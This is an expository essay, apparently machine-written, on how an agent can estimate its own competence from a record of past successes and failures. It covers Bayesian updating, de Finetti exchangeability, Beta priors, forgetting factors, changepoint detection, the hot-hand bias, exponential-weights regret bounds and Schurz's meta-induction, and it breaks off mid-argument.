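# Self-assessment from a track record: how an agent can infer its own competence from past successes and failures

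## What an agent can doubt about itself

An agent assesses itself from a track record when it estimates its own abilities from the outcomes of its past attempts. An agent here is anything that acts on beliefs about what its actions will do, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Its track record is the list of its attempts and their outcomes, sometimes with notes on the circumstances.

An agent succeeds at a task in seven of its first ten attempts, then fails the next five. It looks for a cause, but as far as it can tell, the task, its tools and its method have not changed. What should it believe about its chances of succeeding on the sixteenth attempt?

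Suppose an agent succeeds in seven of its first ten attempts, then fails the next five. If it puts the failures down to bad luck, it will keep its estimate of its success rate at 70%. If it pools all fifteen attempts, it gets 7 out of 15, or 47%. If it looks only at the last five, it gets zero, which can hardly be right given its seven earlier successes. Bad luck could explain the failures, but it would have to be fairly extreme. An agent with a steady 70% chance of success on each attempt fails five given attempts in a row about once in 400 times. It should expect such a run now and then over thousands of attempts, but this agent has made only fifteen.

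### Competence, judgement and self-trust

"Doubting oneself" covers at least three different doubts, and the five failures could feed any of them.

The simplest thing an agent can doubt about itself is its competence, the probability that it will succeed at a given kind of task in given conditions. Self-confidence is the agent's own estimate of that probability, and self-doubt is a low or falling estimate. A learner driver who has botched four of her last five attempts at parallel parking has good reason to doubt her competence at parking, but she need not doubt anything else. If she says she will succeed about one time in five, she is probably right, and she may be entirely confident that she will turn up for her next lesson.

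An agent can doubt its judgemental reliability, which is how often its beliefs turn out true at each level of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who settles on a diagnosis of embolism, a blocked blood vessel, before someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she now has reason to doubt her reading of the lab tests, and so to check it again or ask a colleague. In a second example, a pilot recalculates her fuel in flight and concludes that she can reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she planned for. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where thin air can cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement and that people rarely notice at its onset. The altimeter reading is not evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, but it gives her reason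 to doubt her arithmetic. A person on the ground who did the same sum from the same instrument readings would have no such reason. Philosophers disagree about how far the doctor and the pilot should then lower their confidence.

A log that records stated confidence alongside outcomes makes it easy to distinguish an agent's competence from the reliability of its self-judgement. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes such a log for language models. Each entry holds the task, the model's reflection on its own solution, its stated confidence, the graded outcome, and a lesson the model writes after seeing the grade. In one sample entry, a model judges whether an inequality always holds and gets it wrong with a stated confidence of 0.85. The designers never show the model these lessons while it reflects on an ungraded solution, because knowing outcomes biases self-judgement. If a model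 claims 50% confidence on each of a hundred tasks and gets 90 right, it is very good at the tasks but a poor judge of its own answers. If it claims 20% each time and gets 20 right, it is bad at the tasks but perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Competence and reliability are harder to tell apart in diagnosis, because the task is itself a judgement and both are measured from the same outcomes. A doctor's competence is the share of patients she diagnoses correctly. Her reliability is how often she is right when she is 60% sure, when she is 95% sure, and so on. Two doctors with the same competence can differ a good deal in reliability.

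Self-trust is an agent's expectation that it will later act, or judge, as well as it now plans to. In *Agency and Evidence*, the philosophers Marušić and Schwenkler imagine someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has an 80% chance of getting a starting place in the lottery. If she gets one, and nothing outside her control goes wrong, there is also an 80% chance that she will run. They argue that she nevertheless cannot treat the two chances alike. She can sensibly decide to run on condition that she gets a place, but not on condition that she runs. If she treats whether she follows through as something to forecast, she is committed to something like "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't". They think she should still weigh the difficulty when she asks whether the project is worth the effort and when she chooses how to train.

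A standard example from ethics supports the opposite view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and does it, the student gets a first-rate offer. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and does nothing, the student gets no offer. She is able to review the paper, but if she agreed, she would later freely fail to do it. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree because what matters is what she could do, while actualists hold that she ought to decline because what she would in fact do matters too. On either view, she is highly competent at reviewing once she sits down to it, but her self-trust should be low. It is hard to accept that she may set her record aside because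 reviewing the paper is up to her, when the student would suffer if she were wrong.

Ordinary promises raise the same difficulty. *The Promising Puzzle* points out that if people should promise only what they rationally believe they will do, and should believe only what their evidence supports, then many promises to quit smoking or to be on time look improper, even though they are among the promises that matter most. An agent can also doubt its later judgement. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to entrance him, though he did not doubt his judgement when he gave the order.

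A list of successes and failures can't distinguish between these doubts, because the same five failures could have different causes. The agent may have become worse at the task. It may have misjudged something along the way, such as whether the circumstances had changed. Or it may have planned to check every step but failed to do so all five times.

### What five failures do to a belief

Much of the formal work on this kind of inference starts from Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how strongly to believe things and how to revise those beliefs with evidence. It represents degrees of belief as numbers between 0 and 1, called credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. The first is that credences should obey the rules of probability, so that they sum to 1 over a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities. The second is that they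 should change by conditionalization. When an agent learns some evidence, it lowers its credence in every possibility incompatible with that evidence to 0, then scales up the others by a common factor, keeping their ratios the same, until they sum to 1 again.

Suppose that after its first ten attempts the agent thinks its competence from now on is either 0.7 or 0.3, with a credence of 0.9 in the higher figure and 0.1 in the lower. These credences, which it holds before seeing new evidence, are its prior. They imply that it will succeed on the next attempt with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

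The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the attempts are independent, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243 at a competence of 0.7, and 0.7⁵ = 0.16807 at a competence of 0.3.

It may help to picture the agent's credence as 100,000 counters. The agent puts 90,000 on the higher competence and 10,000 on the lower, and within each pile it spreads the counters over every way in which five attempts can turn out. About 219 counters in the large pile and 1,681 in the small one sit on "five failures". When the failures happen, the agent sweeps all the other counters off the table. Of the 1,900 that remain, 1,681 belong to the lower competence. In symbols:

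$$P(0.3 \mid \text{five failures}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.16807}{0.1 \times 0.16807 + 0.9 \times 0.00243} \approx 0.885$$

This new credence is the posterior. It lowers the forecast for the sixth attempt to 0.115 × 0.7 + 0.885 × 0.3, or about 35%.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the agent had given the lower competence a credence of only 0.01, the same five failures would have raised it to 0.41, and the forecast would have been about 54%. If the agent had given it zero credence, no number of failures would have moved the forecast from 70%, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

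The two norms do not even determine whether a run of successes or failures should raise or lower an agent's forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that after a hundred observed ravens, all black, some coherent priors raise the credence that the next one will be black, and others lower it. Failures can also justify a higher forecast. If exactly one of ten keys fits a lock, the first key tried has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and after five wrong keys the next has a 1 in 5 chance. An agent that lowers its forecast after five failures is therefore making an assumption about the process behind its results, and it needs some reason to think that its task is unlike trying the keys. The counting rules that statisticians use for such forecasts build in this assumption.

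### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

The calculation also assumed that what an agent reasons about cannot affect its reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. If Alexei loses five times in a row, he can conclude that he was wrong about which game he is playing, but he has no reason to wonder whether the game has affected his brain. AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is the formal version of Alexei.

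The other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, as is every person: a physical part of the world she models, smaller than that world and changeable by it. For example, the pilot's altimeter reading of 10,500 feet matters to her arithmetic only because her brain is in the cabin, short of oxygen like the rest of her body.

Bayesian conditionalization is a problem for an agent smaller than its world. The method starts with a set of possible worlds and discards those the evidence rules out. This works well if the set includes the true world, an assumption called realizability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy cannot store even one fully accurate model of a world that contains her, so she has to reason in some other way. The agent in the worked example had two hypotheses, and nothing guaranteed that either was true.

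*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the size limit mathematically. It represents the agent as an automaton, a simple machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state, that occupies a finite region of the environment and runs on the environment's rules. Conway's Game of Life is one suitable environment. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so in principle one of them could be an agent. However large such an agent is, it fills only finitely many cells of the infinite grid.

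The same work complicates the contrast between Alexei and Emmy. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the surroundings can affect the automaton's internal state only through its inputs, then it behaves just like an ordinary agent in an environment it partly observes. An agent can therefore be inside its world and still have a clean boundary. The pilot lacks that boundary because the oxygen level affects her thinking directly, without her first observing it.

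An embedded agent also has to predict its own actions. A conventional model of the environment takes those actions as given and predicts what the agent will observe. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) compares this with a joint model, which predicts the whole future sequence of actions and observations. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of agents that use joint models in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Such an agent is uncertain about both itself and its environment, and what it learns about one can be evidence about the other.

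### Three questions about the sixth attempt

It is debatable whether an agent is justified in lowering its estimate of its own competence when it can't explain its failures. The agent in the worked example did so, using the hypothesis "competence 0.3", which gives a number but no cause. One could argue that an agent should find out what went wrong before it thinks less of itself, or that waiting for a diagnosis is a way of ignoring five failures.

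Even if the update is legitimate, the agent may not have learned anything about itself. The chance of success could be 0.3 under either "I have become worse at this" or "this has become harder", and the forecast for the sixth attempt would then be the same. An agent could reach that figure without any opinion of itself, simply by learning how often attempts of this kind succeed in similar surroundings. It is therefore unclear whether self-doubt adds anything to ordinary learning about the environment.

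An embedded agent is part of the world it is forecasting. It has just failed five times, and whatever caused those failures may also have caused errors in its calculation of the posterior. The truth may not be among the hypotheses it is able to consider. Its forecast may also affect the sixth attempt, because an agent that puts its chances at 35% may try differently from one that puts them at 70%, or may not try at all.

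## Inferring competence from counts of success and failure

An agent that can't explain its five failures can still count them. There is an argument that the count is enough, and that the agent should lower its forecast for the sixth attempt whatever the cause turns out to be. It rests on three premises:

1. The agent judges its attempts exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes carries no information, only the numbers of successes and failures. This covers future attempts as well as past ones, in a series that could go on indefinitely.
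2. It knows nothing that sets the next attempt apart from the earlier ones.
3. Its prior is not dogmatic. It isn't certain of its competence in advance, and it doesn't rule out any success rate.

If all three hold, every failure lowers the forecast, and over a long series the forecast approaches the observed frequency of success. The agent doesn't need to know why it failed.

### Why exchangeable outcomes are informative

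Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, treat exchangeability as a judgement about information. An agent that makes this judgement gives "success, failure, failure" the same probability as "failure, failure, success" or any other reordering. Their example is an urn of white and black balls in an unknown proportion. The proportion is fixed, and a person drawing from the urn sees nothing to learn from the order of the colours.

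Independence is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and it would prevent any learning. If an agent treats its attempts as independent, each with a 70% chance of success, no outcome changes the chance it assigns to success on the next attempt. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) also explains that exchangeability allows learning from the past, while strict independence does not.

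In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what an agent commits itself to when it judges an endless series of successes and failures exchangeable. Its probability for any particular series of *n* outcomes with *k* successes must have the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta)$$

where θ is a success rate between 0 and 1, and π spreads the agent's credence over the possible rates. In words, the agent must bet as if it had a fixed but unknown success rate, with attempts independent once that rate is given. It need not believe that such a rate exists. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) stresses this "as if": for de Finetti, probabilities were one gambler's judgements, and the theorem explains how gamblers with different opinions come to agree as results accumulate. An agent with no idea what its competence consists of can therefore still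 reason about it as a number.

It takes one line to show that a failure lowers the forecast. Let *m* be the mean of θ under the agent's credences, which is its forecast for the next attempt, and let *V* be the variance. After one failure the forecast becomes

$$\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{E[1-\theta]} = m-\frac{V}{1-m}$$

The drop, V/(1 − m), is positive unless the agent was already certain of its success rate, in which case V is zero. The less sure the agent was, the more one failure lowers its estimate.

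Fortini and Petrone show that the forecast and the observed frequency converge to the same limit with probability one. That probability is the agent's own, so the strength of the guarantee depends on its prior. If an agent allows only for success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 but in fact succeeds half the time, it will swing forever between near-certainty of one rate and near-certainty of the other. The agent therefore must not rule out any rate.

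*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) presents this kind of convergence as a solution to Hume's problem of induction, the question of why the future should resemble the past. That seems to overstate the result, because an agent that judges future attempts exchangeable with past ones has already assumed that they are alike. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti did not think that rationality requires exchangeability, and regarded it as a personal judgement about the situation the agent is learning from. So the argument can't force self-doubt on an agent that rejects exchangeability.

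The series also has to be able to continue. If a person tries ten keys in a lock at random, the outcomes are exchangeable, since the right key is equally likely to turn up at any point. Yet each wrong key raises the chance that the next one will work. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover a series that ends after ten attempts. *Redesigning quantum theory* notes that the theorem holds only approximately for finite series, with an error that can be calculated. Similarly, when an agent works through a short list of methods, one of which must work, each failure should raise its forecast of success on the next attempt.

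### Fifteen attempts with a Beta prior

The usual prior for a success rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the agent updates it by adding 1 to *a* for each success and 1 to *b* for each failure. Beta(1,1) spreads credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 1.

An agent that starts from Beta(1,1) updates by adding its successes to the first parameter and its failures to the second. After seven successes and three failures, it holds Beta(8,4), and its forecast probability of success on the next attempt is the mean, 8/12, or 0.67. Five more failures take it to Beta(8,9) and lower the forecast to 8/17, or 0.47.

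The result is a weighted average of the prior mean, 0.5, and the observed frequency, 7/15, with the prior counting as two attempts and the record as fifteen. Fortini and Petrone cite a proof by Diaconis and Ylvisaker that the Beta is the only prior for which the forecast is always a weighted average of this kind. With other priors, the agent's forecast can fall in uneven steps. A Beta prior can also make the forecast change slowly while still letting it respond to evidence. An agent that started from Beta(70,30), as though it remembered a hundred earlier attempts, would go from 0.70 to 0.67 after the same five failures.

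Pólya's urn, a process with no fixed success rate, produces the same forecasts. The urn starts with one "success" ball and one "failure" ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned along with another of the same colour. After seven successes and three failures, it holds eight success balls and four failure balls, which are the Beta counts. *Redesigning quantum theory* gives the urn as the standard example of draws that are exchangeable without being independent. Each failure in the urn makes the next one more likely, whereas a failure by an agent with a fixed, unknown competence only provides evidence about that competence. Any given series of outcomes is equally probable under both processes, so an agent cannot tell from its track record, however long, whether its failures are reducing its competence or only revealing it.

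### Giving recent attempts more weight

Equal weighting counts an old failure as much as a recent one. An agent can partly relax this assumption and still learn from frequencies. Fortini and Petrone describe a condition weaker than exchangeability, in which the next attempt and every later attempt have the same chance of success, given the past. The agent therefore doesn't expect its forecast to drift up or down, and its forecasts still converge to the observed frequency. An agent that expects to improve with practice, or to tire, doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

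A simple way to track a changing success rate is to gradually give older outcomes less weight. Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, studied programs that repeatedly choose among options whose success rates change over time. Before adding each new outcome, their method multiplies the stored counts of successes and failures by a factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent holds Beta(8,4) and multiplies both numbers by 0.8 before each of the five failures. The 8 shrinks to 2.62. The 4 shrinks too, but the new failures bring it up to 4.67. The mean falls to about 0.36, compared with 0.47 under equal weighting. In Raj and Kalyani's version, the two counts from the prior never shrink, so the mean would end at 0.38.

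Forgetting makes the estimate less precise when competence is stable. With a factor of 0.8, the agent's record never carries more weight than five attempts at full weight. If its competence stays at 0.7, its estimate will keep fluctuating, typically by about 15 percentage points either way, as much after ten thousand attempts as after fifty. An agent that weighted all ten thousand attempts equally would know its rate to within about half a percentage point.

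Raj and Kalyani also shrink the counts for options that the program did not choose, so its estimate for a neglected option stays nearly the same but becomes less certain. This seems about right for self-assessment. Someone who last parked a car ten years ago has no new evidence about her parking, but she should be less sure of her old estimate.

### Looking for a break in the record

Gradual forgetting is suitable when competence drifts. If competence may have dropped suddenly, the agent can calculate the probability that it did. For example, it might assign a 5% prior probability to a drop to 0.2 just before the first of the five failures.

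With no drop, five failures in a row had a probability of about 1.3%. That is higher than the 1 in 400 for an agent with a known rate of 0.7, because this agent was never sure of its rate. It would expect the first failure with probability 4/12, the second with 5/13, then 6/14, 7/15 and 8/16, and these multiply to 0.0128. With the drop, the probability was 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{drop}\mid\text{five failures})=\frac{0.05\times0.328}{0.05\times0.328+0.95\times0.0128}\approx0.57$$

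The forecast for the next attempt is 0.57 × 0.2 + 0.43 × 0.47, or about 0.32.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1% instead of 5%, the drop would become 21% probable and the forecast would be 0.42. The timing is also suspect, because the agent put the drop just before the streak after seeing the streak. If it had given 5% to a single drop at *some* point in its fifteen attempts, spread evenly over the fourteen gaps between them, this gap would have received about 0.4%. Compared only with no drop at all, a drop at this point would then be about 9% probable. An agent that would give 5% to any gap as readily as to this one expects a drop about every twenty attempts, which may be reasonable for a tired person but is hard to believe of a calculator.

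*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method that avoids choosing the date by hand. The agent tracks the "run length", the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or resets to zero, with the chance of a reset fixed in advance. For each possible run length, the agent makes a forecast from the data since the change. It then averages the forecasts, giving more weight to run lengths that predicted the data well. In a test on measurements taken while drilling a well, the method placed changes where the average reading jumped, and these jumps reflect the layers of rock. Its uncertainty grew straight after each change because there was little data about the new layer.

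Their method restarts from the prior after a change, rather than fixing a new value in advance like the 0.2 above. If the failing agent restarts from Beta(1,1), five failures after a change have a probability of 1/6, the probability of a change becomes 41%, and the forecast is 0.34. This is close to the earlier 0.32, so the choice of 0.2 had little effect on the forecast.

The method needs more memory than forgetting. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), which applies this inference to choosing among options whose success rates switch, points out that every step adds another run length to store. Forgetting needs only two numbers and often approximates the answer well.

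### Chance or change

The agent has three forecasts, 0.47, 0.36 and 0.32, from the same record. Which one it should use depends on how often its competence changes and whether the changes are gradual or sudden.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, set out the trade-off for an agent tracking the average size of a reward. Volatility is how fast the true average changes, and stochasticity is how much single outcomes scatter around it by chance. The best weight for a new outcome is

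$$\alpha=\frac{w+v}{w+v+s}$$

where *w* is the agent's present uncertainty, *v* the volatility and *s* the stochasticity, all as variances. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the new outcome gets half the weight. If s rises to 8, its weight falls to 0.2. If v rises to 7 instead, its weight rises to 0.8. The formula is for rewards of varying size, but the counting rules behave in a similar way. Under equal weighting, the fifteenth attempt has a weight of 1/17 and later ones get less and less. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the weight of each new outcome levels off at 1/5.

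Both volatility and stochasticity make outcomes surprising, so an agent can easily take one for the other. Piray and Daw point to a difference in the pattern. When the underlying average moves, neighbouring outcomes resemble each other. When outcomes scatter by chance, they don't. An agent that wants to know whether its competence changes should therefore see whether its earlier failures came in clumps. The failing agent has only three earlier failures to look at, which is very little to go on, so what it knows about its task has to do most of the work. A program that runs the same code on the same kind of input has reason to weight its attempts equally, a person on a long shift should expect to drift, and a machine with a part that can snap should expect a jump. (Some methods for combining forecasts avoid the choice by needing no probability model at all.)

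The feeling that something has changed is an unreliable guide to whether it has. In simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a learner that could not represent chance mistook random variation for change, and gave more weight to each new outcome as outcomes became noisier. People may do something similar. In an experiment in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants correctly gave new outcomes more weight when volatility was high. But they did not adjust for noise overall, and when volatility was low, they gave new outcomes more weight as noise increased, when they should have given them less.

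Even in random sequences, people respond faster and more accurately to a stimulus that continues a local run. Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, examined whether this is a by-product of adapting to a changing world. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* proposes instead that people let old observations fade because precise beliefs take effort to maintain. Heilbron and Meyniel (2019), in *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans*, used people's confidence reports to test whether they detect changes or learn in a simpler way, and the results favour detection. But if people let old observations fade partly to save effort, a person's sense that her latest failures matter most may come partly from the limits of her memory.

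### Which attempts to count

All of these methods take the list of attempts as given. But every attempt belongs to many classes, and the estimate depends on which class the agent counts. This is the reference-class problem, and the counting rule doesn't solve it. Starting from Beta(1,1), the agent estimates its chance of success as 0.47 from its fifteen attempts at this task, but as 1/7, or 0.14, from the five most recent. If it had also succeeded in 150 of 200 attempts at broadly similar tasks and pooled everything, it would get 0.73.

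Choosing the wrong class of tasks to count can lead to poor decisions. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, had 410 people solve anagrams in levels of increasing difficulty. Those who passed the easy first level could stop with €10 or go on. If they went on, they would get €4 if they failed the next level, or €14 if they passed, with the option of playing for more. Of the slowest third of players, 102 passed the first level, about 55 of those went on, and five passed the next level. Some may have gone on because they liked the gamble. But Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also found that low-ability players regained their confidence about the harder levels after passing the easy one, as if they were counting both kinds of anagram together.

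De Finetti's own reply was partial exchangeability. The agent treats attempts as exchangeable within each class, such as easy anagrams and hard anagrams, and lets results in one class inform its forecasts in the other to a limited degree. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* reports that he saw this as a kind of reasoning by analogy. The agent no longer has to choose between pooling all its results and pooling none, but it must still judge how similar the classes are.

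As far as the failing agent can tell, its task, tools and method are the same as before, so its only reason to start a new class after the tenth attempt is that the failures begin there. If it draws the line for that reason and then counts only the failures beyond it, it uses the same failures twice, first to place the line and then to estimate its competence. The change-point calculation avoids this because the agent has to give the break a prior probability before the failures can support it.

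### Failures with a common cause

Five failures that may share a cause can be weaker evidence of incompetence than five independent failures. Suppose an agent made its first ten attempts on days when its tool worked, then made five more in one afternoon, when the tool may have had a hidden fault, and failed at all five. If the tool has a fault that makes every attempt fail on 5% of afternoons, and the probability of five failures with a working tool is 0.0128, then the probability of a fault given the five failures is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0128), or about 80%. The agent's estimate of its competence with a working tool therefore falls only from 0.67 to 0.63, roughly what it would be if the agent counted the afternoon as a single failure.

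The agent's chance of success on the sixth attempt is about 9% if it tries again the same afternoon with the same tool, and about 60% if it waits for another day. So an agent that suspects a common cause should count afternoons as well as attempts, which is partial exchangeability again, with the attempts grouped by occasion. It should also try again under different conditions before it concludes much about itself. Five failures on one afternoon are weaker evidence about its ability than five on separate days, and it can recognize this without settling how to divide the blame between its ability and its circumstances.

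This objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. The five failures still lower the agent's estimate of its competence unless the agent is certain that shared bad luck caused them.

### Incomplete records

An agent's record of its attempts may also be incomplete. Suppose it succeeds 70% of the time, remembers every failure and forgets half its successes. Out of 100 attempts, it will remember 35 successes and 30 failures, so it will estimate its success rate at about 54%. More attempts will make it more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 70%.

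If the agent knows how selective its memory is, it can correct for this. Here it would double the remembered successes and get back to 70%. Usually it won't know, so it needs to record outcomes as they happen. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes this for AI agents. Capability estimates should come from benchmark and task results, personal history should come from logs that reveal tampering, and outside services should make the authoritative entries. This is a company's position paper and reports no experiments, but the proposal follows fairly directly from the arithmetic.

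Selection can also distort the evidence about how agents learn. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues note that when people can leave a study after bad news, those whose confidence fell most tend to leave, so failure seems to hardly affect those who remain.

### The bias in reading streaks

Looking through a log for what tends to happen after a failure is a surprisingly bad way for an agent to find out whether its failures run in streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, show why with three flips of a fair coin. Among the sequences where at least one flip comes right after a head, the share of those flips that are also heads averages 5/12, not the 1/2 one would expect.

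Two of the eight possible sequences, TTT and TTH, have no flip that follows a head. The other six give these shares:

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 1 |

The six shares average 5/12, but pooling the flips gives four heads out of eight, exactly half. The bias comes from giving each sequence the same weight, although heads after heads are concentrated in the sequences with more flips to record. Someone with a single log can't avoid this bias, since she has only one sequence and can't know which.

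Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the bias exists for any fixed success rate strictly between 0 and 1. It generally shrinks as the record gets longer and grows with the length of the streak. In a hundred fair flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 0.35. The same bias affects failures. In a log of fifteen independent attempts, an agent that fails half the time should expect about 46% of the attempts right after a failure to fail too. A figure of 50% is therefore slight evidence that its failures cluster, though the agent may conclude that they don't.

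Researchers made this mistake for decades. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared how basketball players shot after streaks of hits and of misses, found no sign of a "hot hand", and concluded that belief in it was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the bias in the same data and found significant evidence of streaks, with large effects. They add that players and fans may still overestimate the hot hand or see it where it doesn't exist.

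An agent can avoid the bias in several ways. It can keep making attempts until a fixed number of them have followed a streak. Miller and Sanjurjo also describe splitting runs of successes into blocks that don't overlap. The agent can instead compare how probable its whole record is with and without a change in competence, as the change-point calculation does. The Beta count also avoids the bias because it uses every attempt.

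The basketball result also bears on exchangeability, because if a player's chance of scoring depends on her last few shots, the order of her hits and misses contains information that a simple count omits. Equal weighting therefore looks harder to defend for skilled human performance than it did when the hot hand was widely considered an illusion. An agent whose performance works the same way should lower its estimate below 0.47 after its last five failures.

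## Trusting a method for its results alone

The Beta count assumes exchangeability, and the methods for tracking change require a guess at how fast competence drifts or how often it changes abruptly. An agent may have no good basis for either the assumption or the guess. It can still have a guarantee for an easier problem than estimating its chance of success. It can choose between its own judgement and an alternative, aiming only to do nearly as well as whichever turns out to be better.

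Suppose a doctor can reach a diagnosis by using her own judgement, following a checklist, or asking a colleague. She records how often each method is right and relies more on those with better records. Her self-confidence is then the weight she gives her own judgement. She doesn't need to know why she makes mistakes, or to assume that any of the methods is sound.

### Weighting methods by their errors

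Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice. The "experts" can be people, rules or programs. The agent starts by giving each method the same weight, then repeats four steps:

1. Each method produces a recommendation.
2. The agent picks one method at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.
3. The agent finds out how every method would have done and records a loss for each, from 0 for a perfect result to 1 for the worst possible.
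4. It multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where ℓ is that method's loss and η, the learning rate, sets how heavily errors count.

The name for this updating rule is exponential weights. Suppose the agent's own judgement errs 6 times in 10, a default rule errs 3 times, each error has a loss of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The weight on the agent's own judgement is then

$$\frac{e^{-0.5\times 6}}{e^{-0.5\times 6}+e^{-0.5\times 3}}=\frac{0.0498}{0.0498+0.2231}\approx 0.18$$

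It started at 0.5, so the agent now follows its own judgement a little less than one time in five.

This number depends only on the gap between the two error counts, so it does not estimate competence. The agent would also get 0.18 if its judgement had erred 303 times and the rule 300 times. If its judgement had erred 40 times in 50 while the rule erred all 50 times, the weight on its judgement would be above 0.99, yet the agent could still expect to be wrong most of the time.

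### The bound on regret

Regret is the agent's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single method in hindsight. With *N* methods, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and 1, exponential weights keep the regret below

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

if the agent sets the learning rate to $\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$. The bound holds for every possible sequence of losses. An opponent who knows the weights could even choose the losses, as long as the opponent can't foresee the agent's random pick.

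The proof follows the total weight of all the methods, which starts at 1. The total can never be smaller than the weight of the best method, which is $\frac{1}{N}e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that method's total loss is *L\**. But the total also shrinks whenever the agent expects a loss. In a round where the expected loss is ℓ, it shrinks to at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ of what it was, by an inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma. So if the agent's expected losses add up to *L*,

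$$\frac{1}{N}e^{-\eta L^*}\le e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The rate above balances them. The agent can't lose much without reducing the total weight of the pool, and a good method in the pool keeps that total from falling far.

In the worked example, with ten rounds and a learning rate of 0.5, the right-hand side is about 2. The agent should therefore expect at most about 5 errors, whatever order the errors came in, compared with 3 for the default rule and 6 for its own judgement. This bound is weak, but the bound per round improves as the number of rounds grows. Over a thousand rounds with two methods and the best learning rate, the regret is below 19 errors, or fewer than 2 per hundred rounds. With a thousand methods, it is below 59. The agent can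 therefore consider many alternatives to its own judgement and still keep its regret low.

Some regret is unavoidable. If the outcomes are a thousand tosses of a fair coin, any method of predicting them makes 500 errors on average. But whichever of "always heads" and "always tails" turns out to be better makes about 13 fewer on average, through luck alone.

Exponential weights use only the totals, as the Beta count does, but they don't require the agent to assume that order is uninformative. They guarantee only that the agent will nearly keep up with the best *fixed* method, which is a weak guarantee if its own judgement was good for ten attempts and then became bad. The agent can strengthen the guarantee by adding combined methods to the pool, such as "own judgement for the first ten attempts, then the default rule". Over fifteen attempts, there are 30 ways to use two methods with at most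 one switch, and the bound rises from 2.3 extra errors to 5.1, which is nearly worthless with so few attempts. Over 1,500 attempts, the bound with one switch allowed is at most about 5 extra errors per hundred.

### Meta-induction and Hume's problem

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to justify induction itself. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he calls a method meta-inductive if it chooses among other methods, or combines them, according to their past success. His argument goes roughly as follows:

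1. Nobody can show without circularity that learning from experience is reliable, since any evidence for its reliability would come from experience.
2. It is a mathematical fact, true in every possible world, that meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as the best method the agent has access to, with a bounded shortfall before then.
3. An agent that doesn't know which method will work is therefore justified in using meta-induction.
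4. Ordinary scientific induction has so far had a better record than rivals such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction recommends relying on it.

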